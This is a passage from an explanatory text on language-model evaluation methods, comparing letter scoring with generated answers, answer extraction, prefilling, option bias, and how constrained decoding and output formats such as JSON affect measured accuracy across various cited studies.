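| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave different answers to half of the questions, but accuracy differed by only six points. Most of the disagreements must have been on questions the model got wrong under both methods, or gains and losses that canceled out. Two methods can therefore have similar accuracy even when many of their answers differ. This matters most for opinion surveys, which have no answer key. On 414 survey questions, up to 66% of the answers disagreed, partly because some of the models' written responses were refusals.

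Even an example with no content could shift the letter scores when it was added to the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a dummy question with options such as "Option 1" and "Option 2", followed by "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest score on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start its answer with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

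Looking for the letter at a later position doesn't fully solve the problem. In a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 7B usually wrote "Answer: C", which puts the letter in the third token, and that Llama 2 models always started with a space token. Scoring the letters at these later positions made the results slightly more stable, but they were still less stable than the written answers. On MMLU, Gemma 7B got 30.2% when scored by its first token and 50.8% when scored by its text.

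### Starting the reply for the model

Another solution, called prefilling, is to write the beginning of the reply so that the letter is the natural next token. LMQL's classifier already works this way, since its fixed text ends with "considered to be" directly before the hole. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues tested prefilling on eight chat models and 14 benchmarks in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025). They started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " and then scored the letters as usual.

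Prefilling addresses two faults. The first token may not be a letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may be a letter that isn't meant as an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", which a scorer would record as A.

Prefilling raised every model's average accuracy, by between 1.8 points for Ministral 8B and 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the question was less reliable. On ARC-Easy, that instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%. But prefilling lowered Gemma 7B's score on a test of moral judgments from 77.5% to 64.3%. Cappelletti and colleagues chose their wording because it did well across the benchmarks in preliminary trials, so other wordings may raise accuracy less.

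Their results show that the probability a model gives to tokens outside the permitted answers sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid letter in only 2.4% of cases. Scoring just the letters still gave the right answer 97.1% of the time, because the model usually ranked the correct letter above the others even when its most probable token was something else. Prefilling raised the share of valid first tokens to 100% but accuracy by little more than one percentage point. On the same benchmark, prefilling raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 31.8% to 98.3%.

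The probabilities also became better calibrated, which matters to anyone who uses LMQL's distribution clause for more than the top label. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

Prefilling suits models that can answer at once. If a model needs to work through a problem, starting its reply with "my answer is" keeps it from reasoning before it answers. The program can instead let the model write out its reasoning and then score the options, as the review classifier does.

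### Preferences for letters and positions

A model may prefer a letter or a place in the list regardless of the option's content. To detect this, researchers compute the recall for each letter, the share of questions with that correct letter that the model gets right. If the correct answers are evenly mixed and the model has no such preference, the four recalls should be about equal. For example, if the recalls for A, B, C and D were 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their standard deviation would be 0.12, and the model would probably be choosing A too often.

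In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options of each MMLU question several times and measured how much the chosen content varied. They used entropy, which is 0 if the model always picks the same content and 2 if it picks all four options equally often.

| Model | Entropy of letter scores | Entropy of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
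| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Mistral was the only one of the four that usually began its answers with the letter, and the only one for which the two methods were equally stable. Much of the other models' apparent instability came from scoring a token that wasn't their answer. But even the written answers changed with the order of the options, more than they did with typing errors or swapped words in the question.

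A method called PriDe estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the scores. In these tests it reduced the bias, but for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, whose letter scores and written answers disagreed more than half the time, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected scores. A programmer can also ask each question with the options in several orders and combine the results, which multiplies the computation by the number of orders.

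The solved examples in a prompt can also make a model prefer certain letters. OLMES therefore uses examples whose correct answers are balanced across the letters, avoiding sets such as four As and one B. The order of the examples can matter too. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

### How large the gap is in current models

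In their 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues compared option scoring with generated answers on RedSage-Bench. They found a gap between the two for eight of their ten models, with a median of 2.8 percentage points and a maximum of 40.9.

| Model | Option scoring | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

The gaps for these two models run in opposite directions, probably for different reasons. Qwen3.6 normally reasons before it answers, and option scoring prevents that. Gemma-4 seems to have lost points because the benchmark's extractor didn't recognize its answers, since it rose five places when the team used a more tolerant extractor and uniform settings. Using either method for every model would therefore have understated one of the two. For most models the choice changes scores by a few points, which is enough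 to reorder models with similar scores.

Verma kept the model fixed and varied the method. On a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored as follows.

| Prompt and scoring | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chat format, generated answer, no examples | 77.2% |
| Chat format, generated answer, five examples | 75.2% |
| Plain text, option scoring, five examples | 75.8% |
| Chat format, letter scored at the first position | 21.1% |

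The first three results are within two points of each other, but the last is below the 25% expected from guessing. The scorer assumed that the reply would start with the letter, but replies in the chat format didn't reliably do so. When Verma repeated the comparison between generating and scoring in the chat format, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B, so no fixed correction would work for all models. Reading a few dozen replies before the full run would reveal this kind of fault.

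### Errors in reading the answer from the text

Generated answers avoid the first-token problem, but an extractor must then find the answer in the text, and its mistakes can be just as large. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same Qwen3-8B solutions to GSM8K problems. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.4% accuracy, and taking the number after four hash signs gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign gave 54.6%, because it often picked up an intermediate result.

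When the answers are letters, the score can depend on a single character. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the correct letter exactly and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with it. The score also depends on how the harness treats answers it can't parse. On another task in the same audit, the code recognized only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the code left the other 998 out of the total, so it reported a score of 100%. Counting those 998 as wrong would have given 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues measured 70.9% with their own harness.

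*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods with human readers. Four annotators identified the intended answer in 1,000 replies to MMLU questions. The replies came from eight models with between one and eight billion parameters. The table shows how well each method agreed with the annotators for each kind of prompt, measured by Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers.

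| Method | No instructions on format | Reasoning first | Set answer format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Annotators with one another | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the automatic methods worked well when the prompt set a format, but letter scoring was the worst without one. When the models reasoned first, regular expressions found no answer in 8.2% of replies. The models' average score was 57.6% with regular expressions and 60.3% with xFinder. In science and mathematics, regular expressions found no answer in 11.3% of replies.

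xFinder makes errors that are harder to notice. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". The annotators marked contradictory replies like this as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 such contradictions, and xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. Many benchmarks would simply count the final line, so this is partly a question of convention. A second test is more worrying. When a reply didn't commit to any option, xFinder should have reported that there was no answer. With one type of noncommittal reply to MMLU questions, it chose an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those choices were correct. Guessing would give about 25%, so the extractor was evidently answering the questions itself and crediting the result to the model under test.

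### Getting the probabilities

Option scoring needs probabilities that companies don't always provide for their closed models, as Hugging Face noted in 2023. As with stop strings, a programmer should test the exact model before relying on these probabilities. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may also omit some permitted answers.

A programmer who cannot access the probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times with sampling switched on and counting the answers. With 100 replies, the standard error is at most five percentage points. This method takes far more computation than option scoring and needs a reliable way to extract the answer from each reply, but each reply can include its own reasoning, so the counts also reflect how much the verdict varies with the reasoning. If no mask restricts the replies, the share that matches none of the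 permitted answers estimates the probability of an answer outside the list.

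## What a permitted answer guarantees about correctness

An answer is guaranteed to satisfy the rule if decoding under a mask ends with the end-of-text token, or if option scoring selects it from the permitted list. Neither method checks whether the answer is true or even sensible.

One program in LMQL's documentation contains the text "Hello" and a hole called `NAME`, which must have fewer than ten characters. A small OpenAI model filled it with two line breaks and "I am in", probably the start of a longer sentence. This answer is valid because it has nine characters and the rule doesn't require a name. Similarly, the integer rule in the painter problem accepted GPT-J's answer of 480, just as it would have accepted the correct answer, 1,200.

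Enforcing a JSON schema also guarantees an answer's format but not its correctness. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 small tasks. Adding a mask raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Fixing the format sometimes made the answer correct too. For example, two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", gave the right numbers when the mask required numbers.

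Another task called for a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, both with and without a mask, but its output was valid because the schema required at least one function call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under one of the two masking engines, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output still got full marks because Chavan's scoring checked only that the required fields were present.

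### LMQL's own accuracy tests

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured accuracy on two tasks from a public benchmark collection. In Odd One Out, the model must find the word that doesn't belong in a list such as "skirt, dress, pen, jacket". Date Understanding has multiple-choice questions about dates. For both tasks, the LMQL program let the model write reasoning and then scored the listed options. The baseline did the same without constraints on the reasoning.

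| Model | Odd One Out, baseline | Odd One Out, LMQL | Date Understanding, baseline | Date Understanding, LMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 33.33% | 34.52% | 22.89% | 22.89% |
| OPT-30B | 34.52% | 34.52% | 29.16% | 29.16% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 42.86% | 42.86% | 85.29% | 86.10% |

An answer from the permitted list can still be wrong. About two-thirds of GPT-J's answers to Odd One Out were wrong, even though every answer came from the list. The models tested are long out of date, so the scores themselves are of historical interest only.

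The gains with LMQL are tiny. The Odd One Out percentages fit a set of 84 questions, which would mean GPT-J got one more right with LMQL. The list of permitted answers can't explain that gain, because both programs chose from the same options. The team read the outputs and traced the improvement to the rules on the reasoning text, which had to stay under 40 words and couldn't contain a line break or the word "Pick". These rules changed the reasoning the model wrote, which then changed its answer.

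### Why a mask can't make the right answer less likely

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't lower expected accuracy if the mask permits the correct answer and the prompt and reasoning text are the same with and without the mask.

Let $y^*$ be the correct answer and $P(y^*)$ the probability that the model writes it without a mask. As before, $Z_t(y^*)$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to $y^*$. Masking divides each token's probability by this total, so

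$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1(y^*)\,Z_2(y^*)\cdots Z_n(y^*)} \ \geq\ P(y^*)$$

The inequality holds because each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make a probability smaller. The right answer becomes strictly more likely if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step in generating $y^*$. Otherwise the two sides are equal.

This proof concerns sampling, but a similar argument covers greedy decoding. If the model writes $y^*$ without a mask, each token of $y^*$ was the most probable in the whole vocabulary. It is therefore also the most probable of the allowed tokens, so the model writes $y^*$ with the mask too. A wrong answer also stays unchanged if the mask allows all its tokens.

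In an experiment with film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues told four models to answer "Positive" or "Negative" and then restricted them to those two words. Three models scored the same as before, and the fourth rose from 94.6% to 94.8%.

### When the conditions fail

Another mask in the same experiment blocked both labels. The prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the models could answer only with substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 92.6% to 83.4%. The theorem doesn't apply here because the mask blocked the word the model would have used to answer correctly.

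A list can also contain the correct answer but omit a wording that the scorer accepts. Suppose a model answers "twelve" 60% of the time, "12" 5% and "15" 10%, and other words share the remaining 25%. If the scorer accepts both "twelve" and "12", accuracy without a mask is 65%. A mask that allows only digits leaves "12" and "15", and accuracy drops to 33%. If the scorer accepts only "12", the same mask raises accuracy from 5% to 33%.

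This happens in practice with JSON, which models often wrap in a code fence (a line of backticks before and after the code). Many programs accept fenced JSON, but a mask built from the schema alone blocks the opening backticks. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced answers as failures because their prompt asked for plain JSON. They note that anyone who accepts fences must also allow them in the schema for the theorem to hold.

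The condition applies to tokens as well as text, so an engine can violate it by accepting only one way of splitting the text into tokens or by forbidding bridge tokens.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found large drops in accuracy even though the prompt stayed the same and the permitted answers included the right one. Three Qwen3 models received 200 requests, in English and Korean, for which none of the ten tools on offer was suitable, so the right answer was "None". The models answered in three ways: freely, with up to 256 tokens; freely, but only until the first line break; and under a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". Compared with free answers of up to 256 tokens, the mask and the shorter limit together reduced correct answers in four of the six combinations of model and language. The largest drop was 29.5 points, for the smallest model in English, of which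 stopping at the line break accounted for 6.0 points and the mask for 23.5.

The scoring rule probably explains why the mask lost so many correct answers. Lee counted an answer as correct if "None" appeared before the name of any tool, so a full sentence could qualify, but the mask permitted only the bare word. Because decoding was greedy, an answer that began with "None" should still have been correct under the mask, so most of the lost answers must have begun some other way.

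The theorem also doesn't cover constraints that change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a constraint reduces accuracy to zero if it excludes all reasoning that leads to the right answer, and raises it to 100% if it permits only such reasoning. Real constraints on reasoning exclude some good paths and some bad ones, so they can raise or lower accuracy. Examples include LMQL's word limit in Odd One Out and a schema with a single `answer` field, which prevents a model from working through the problem first.

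### How visible failures become silent errors

The theorem does not limit how many wrong answers become valid. In the earlier example with "positive" and "not sure", suppose "positive" is correct. Masking raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.375, as the theorem requires, but raises the probability of "not sure" far more. The share of valid answers that are correct therefore falls from 97% to 37.5%.

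This matters because a program that uses the answers can detect an unreadable one but not a wrong one that looks normal. A hypothetical tally of 100 answers shows a milder case of the effect.

| | Right | Wrong but valid | Unreadable | Errors among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 60 | 25 | 15 | 29% |
| With a mask | 65 | 35 | 0 | 35% |

The mask turns five of the 15 unreadable answers into correct ones and ten into wrong ones. This raises a benchmark score by five points, but a program that used to retry unreadable answers, or pass them to a person, now accepts ten more wrong answers without warning. The error rate among readable answers would rise unless at least 11 of the 15 were correct.

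Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the program would otherwise do with a failure. If the program would discard the failed answer and a wrong one does little harm, five extra right answers are a gain. If the program books meetings or sends payments, an error message usually does less harm than a wrong action.

### How often valid outputs are wrong

Verma measured almost the same proportions as in the invented count. The test used questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Without a schema, 84.5% of Qwen3-8B's calls were in a valid format and 52.0% were correct. With the schema, all were valid and 57.5% were correct. So of the additional 15.5 points of valid calls, 5.5 were correct and 10 were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and the schema didn't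 change their accuracy.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) compared prompts that only asked for JSON with a mask that enforced a schema. In the main test, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 problems, such as two-step arithmetic and keeping track of who holds an object. A second test used a somewhat larger model, and in a third, a model had to fill in a calendar entry for each of 200 requests. The table shows the share of all outputs that were valid and the share that were valid but wrong. Verma's figures for wrong calls are valid calls minus correct calls.

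| Test | Valid, no mask | Valid, mask | Valid but wrong, no mask | Valid but wrong, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, function calls, Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 42.5% |
| Verma, function calls, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Verma, function calls, Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Ray, short problems, three models | 61.5% | 100% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Ray, short problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6% | 98.9% | 43.6% | 75.2% |
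| Ray, calendar entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 8.5% | 52.0% |

In Ray's main test, the mask lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The first figure includes correct answers inside faulty JSON, which a program couldn't have used. The share that was both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. The mask therefore removed few correct answers that the program could have used, but it replaced nearly all the visible failures with wrong answers in valid JSON.

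Silent errors can increase even when accuracy improves. SmolLM2, one of the three models, often failed to produce valid JSON without the mask. Adding the mask raised its accuracy and increased the share of valid outputs by 53.2 percentage points, but wrong answers made up 37.4 of those points.

The calendar test is harder to explain. Both methods produced valid entries every time, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask. Of the 104 faulty entries, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting. When asked for 30 minutes with Leo, for example, the model produced an entry that a calendar program would have accepted, with the right date, time, person and topic but a length of 180 minutes.

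Ray attributes such losses to the limited capacity of small models, which have to solve a problem and format the answer at the same time. But in this test the model formatted its answers perfectly without help. If both runs used the same prompt and greedy decoding, a mask that allowed every valid entry couldn't have changed any of the answers, so something else must have differed. One possible cause is the order of the fields, which a validator ignores but a masking engine often fixes. If the model would otherwise have written the length in a different place, the mask may have forced it to write the length in an unfamiliar context. The experiment doesn't settle this, and a programmer who sees such a drop should compare the two outputs token by token.

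A log that records only whether each output was valid does not show these errors. Ray recommends separately tracking the share of outputs that are valid but wrong, which requires checking a sample of outputs against known answers.

### When the list gives away part of the answer

The theorem's formula also shows how a constraint can make a model look more capable than it is. The more wrong continuations the mask removes, the smaller the $Z_t$ become and the more the right answer's probability rises. If the list contains only the correct answer, every model scores 100%, regardless of how well it would do without the constraint.

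Nguyen and colleagues used constraints that ruled out some wrong answers but not all. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the rule required an answer of exactly four letters. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then answered "oya". The rule forced it to add a letter, which made the answer "oyaa". Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a mask that enforced only the JSON format. Adding the four-letter rule raised its score to 71.0%, and this 17.4-point gain was the largest that such a rule produced in the team's tests.

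A programmer may reasonably supply such a rule, since the number of letters follows from the question. But part of the counting is then built into the mask, so the score no longer measures the model alone. The team's rule for a mathematics competition gave the model less extra information, because the prompt already specified that every answer was an integer from 0 to 999.

Multiple-choice tests reveal more to the model because it can read the options, rule some out, or work backward from each to see which fits. Sometimes it doesn't need the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone.

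| Benchmark | Correct without seeing the question | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which should make guessing harder. But a language model wrote many of the added wrong options, and they evidently differ from the right ones in ways a model can learn. The scores after special training measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

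Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from the options when they also see the question. Let $A_{FT}$ be a model's accuracy when it has to write its own answer, and $A_{MC}$ its accuracy with $k$ options. A model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would score $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$ on the multiple-choice version. The excess over that is

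$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should get 70% with four options, because it would guess a quarter of the remaining 40% correctly. If it gets 82%, that is 12 points more than guessing would explain.

Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, Raman and colleagues found that a model's multiple-choice score was a good guide to its accuracy without options when it reasoned before seeing the options and then picked one immediately. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored much higher than they did without options. Making the wrong options harder didn't reliably reduce this advantage, but replacing one option with "none of the above", which was sometimes the correct answer, reduced it.

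Commercial chatbots also score higher when given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six of them on one day's news questions from April 2026, with and without five options. The gap in scores was about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, so the options also made the models look more alike than they were.

A harness can reduce the leak by hiding the options until the model has finished its reasoning. This works for models that can then reply with a single letter. A reasoning model starts reasoning again once it sees the options, so it is safer to let it write its own answer and compare that with the answer key.

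## Whether constraints lower or raise accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML, although the format should change only how an answer looks. The finding started a dispute about whether constraints make a model's answers worse, and later experiments have supported both sides.

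Tam and colleagues tried three ways of getting formatted answers. JSON mode forces the output to be JSON. Format instructions ask for the format in the prompt but don't enforce it. In conversion, the model answers in ordinary language, then converts its answer to the required format. Conversion scored about as well as answers with no required format for most models, although Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes while converting.

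Constraints can raise accuracy on classification tasks. On DDXPlus, a set of medical-diagnosis questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better with JSON mode on. *Let Me Speak Freely?* suggests that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes in choosing one, while free text can be hard to parse.

The makers of the Outlines library, who have a commercial interest in constrained decoding, published a reply to Tam and colleagues. In that reply, *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the paper's claims and called them "very serious accusations". According to the blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the reply showed that the results for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model to read the answers. The post calls the reply "very compelling", although the post's title still agrees with Tam and colleagues.

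The two sides were partly answering different questions. A programmer choosing between free text and JSON needs to know the total difference in accuracy, including any effect of the new prompt. An experimenter testing whether masking itself lowers accuracy has to keep the prompt the same and change only the mask.

### Why a format might cost accuracy

The simplest explanation for lower accuracy is that some formats leave no room for reasoning. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't work through a long problem if the answer has to come first. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical account of this limit. As *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) summarizes it, a grammar with finitely many outputs and no reasoning text restricts a model to problems in TC⁰, a class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Reasoning text lifts the limit because each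 new token can build on the ones before it.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, measured how output constraints affect accuracy on 100 hard competition problems. GPT-4o solved 56.3% when it could write freely and 17.0% when it had to return JSON with only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised its accuracy to 58.7%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it wrote only the call's arguments without working through the problem.

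Ray's test of small models suggests the same cause. On two-step arithmetic, the models answered correctly 32.2% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON without a mask, and 5.3% of the time under a mask that allowed only an answer field. Without the mask, 3.3% of outputs were both correct and in the requested format. About 90% of the correct answers therefore came in outputs that broke the format, probably because the models had written their working there.

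Unfamiliar wording is another possible cause. In an example from *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025), Llama 3.1 was given a passage about steam-engine valves and asked how engineers provided "lap". It gave the right phrase from the passage when answering in free text, but in JSON it copied a later part of the same sentence, about the exhaust side.

Schall and de Melo found that when models answered a question correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON, the first token of the answer usually had a lower probability in JSON. They conclude that the format pushes models away from the phrasing they would otherwise be likely to produce. However, they selected cases where the JSON answer was wrong, and models tend to assign lower probabilities to wrong answers anyway.

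A format may also shorten the reasoning. Lee and colleagues (not the Lee who tested requests with no suitable tool) compared about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted answers. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. A correct free answer was most likely to become wrong when the format made the output much shorter or much longer. Fan, like Ray, blames the model's limited capacity, which it must divide between the problem and the brackets, field names and quotation marks. Fan used only closed models, so the experiments couldn't test this explanation by looking inside a model.

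### The prompt or the mask

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They used six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four closed ones. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Each model answered freely and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with a place for reasoning before the answer. For the formatted answers, the team used the same prompts with and without a mask. They scored a correct answer as correct even when its format was faulty.

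The table shows averages for the open-weight models with their reasoning mode off.

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free form | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested, no mask | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested, with mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format in the prompt accounted for 4.2 points of the 5.8-point loss, and the mask added the other 1.6. Adding examples or the full grammar to the prompt didn't remove the loss. The mask greatly increased the share of valid outputs, but not to 100%, perhaps because some outputs reached the generation cap of 8,192 tokens before they were complete.

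The team also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for statistical significance, and found a significant effect in 39. The request alone had an effect in 24 of these, the mask alone in 3, and both in 12. These figures support the claim that the prompt matters more, but they don't show that masking is harmless, since in the 12 combinations where both had an effect, the mask added to a loss the request had already caused.

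The mask also lowered accuracy on some tasks by more than the overall average suggests. On MATH-500, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when they were only asked for JSON and 11.0 when the mask was also applied. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8 points, respectively. The theorem that masking can't lower accuracy doesn't apply here, because the mask constrained the reasoning as well as the answer.

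Some of the grammars restricted mathematical writing in particular. The XML grammar allowed no angle brackets inside the reasoning, so a model couldn't write "x < 5". JSON text can't contain an ordinary line break and needs a double backslash for most LaTeX commands. Without the mask, a model could ignore these rules and still get credit for a correct answer. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether these restrictions explain the extra loss in mathematics.

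Their scoring supports part of the reply to Tam and colleagues. When the team used code to extract the answers to MATH-500, they measured an average loss of 10.1 points. When a language model compared the answers with the answer key instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points. About a third of the original loss came from correct answers that the extractor missed.

The team also found losses in writing, where asking for LaTeX lowered the quality score of Qwen3-32B's texts from 56.7 to 49.9. Removing the markup before grading didn't improve the score, so the grader wasn't simply marking down the LaTeX commands.

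### Rules that raise the score

Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about masks in experiments with eleven open models. Their main comparisons kept the prompt and expected format the same and switched the mask on or off. They counted an answer in any other format as wrong, even if a person could easily read it.

With this rule, a mask can greatly raise a model's score without making it better at arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on the GSM8K math problems when the prompt asked for JSON, and 86.7% when the mask enforced it. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its outputs were in a format that the scoring code accepted. A program that needed exactly this format would still benefit from the mask. Qwen3.5-9B, which usually produced the right format without the mask, rose only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

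The team separated rules about format from rules about the answer. Ten models were asked to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before giving a JSON answer. Enforcing the format raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of them. Requiring a four-letter answer helped all ten, including Llama 3 8B, which gained 17.4 points. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model, gained the least, 1.0 point, but it already scored 94.7%. On a harder version with eight names, the length rule raised its accuracy by 3.9 points.

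For GSM8K, the constraint limited answers to whole numbers of zero or more. It helped mainly by standardizing their format, for instance by producing 28, as the scorer required, instead of 28.00. A scorer that treated the two as equal would have marked 28.00 correct without the constraint.

A third kind of rule used the mask to make models begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had improved results in earlier research. On GSM8K, this changed scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%, while the other three models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 6.6-point drop is about two problems per run, and results varied by several points between runs. The AIME results are therefore weak evidence that the phrase either lowers or raises accuracy.

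### A chapter that blames the decoder

Verma reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Three open models answered 200 GSM8K questions five times each, with reasoning mode off. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Free form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
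| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered the three models' scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Verma regards the figure for gpt-oss-20b as less reliable because that model's results varied more.

An earlier run had seemed to show a large effect for Qwen3-8B as well, with only 27.2% of free-form answers correct. Verma distrusted this figure because the model normally gets about 92% on GSM8K. Its reasoning mode had been on, and the generation cap had cut off most answers. Without that check, the chapter would have reported a setup fault as an effect of the format.

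The evidence for the chapter's title comes largely from Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-8B, the only model that both Verma and Lee et al. tested, the mask lowered accuracy only slightly on GSM8K. On the harder problems in MATH-500, the request for JSON lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.1 points, and the mask lowered it by another 6.5. The studies also differed in other ways.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Masking software for open models | Correct answers in a faulty format |
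|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 6 open, 4 closed | Competition math, science, logic puzzles, writing | vLLM | counted |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 11 open | Word problems, competition math, joining letters | Litelines, which uses the core of Outlines | not counted |
| Verma | 3 open | 200 word problems | vLLM 0.23 | not stated |

(vLLM is a widely used program for running open-weight models.)

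The last column may explain much of the disagreement. When a prompt asks for JSON, some models reason in ordinary text and put the JSON at the end. A mask that requires an opening brace as the first token prevents this. Nguyen and colleagues counted both these outputs and fenced JSON as failures, so preventing them could only help. If they had used a tolerant extractor, the correct answers in those outputs would have counted, and the same mask could have appeared to lower accuracy.

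Nguyen and colleagues' results for a related model, Llama 3 8B, show how much the measured effect can depend on scoring. On GSM8K, the model scored 42.1% when prompted for JSON and 71.8% under a mask that also required a whole number, a gain of nearly 30 points by this measure. Verma measured a 25-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same benchmark.

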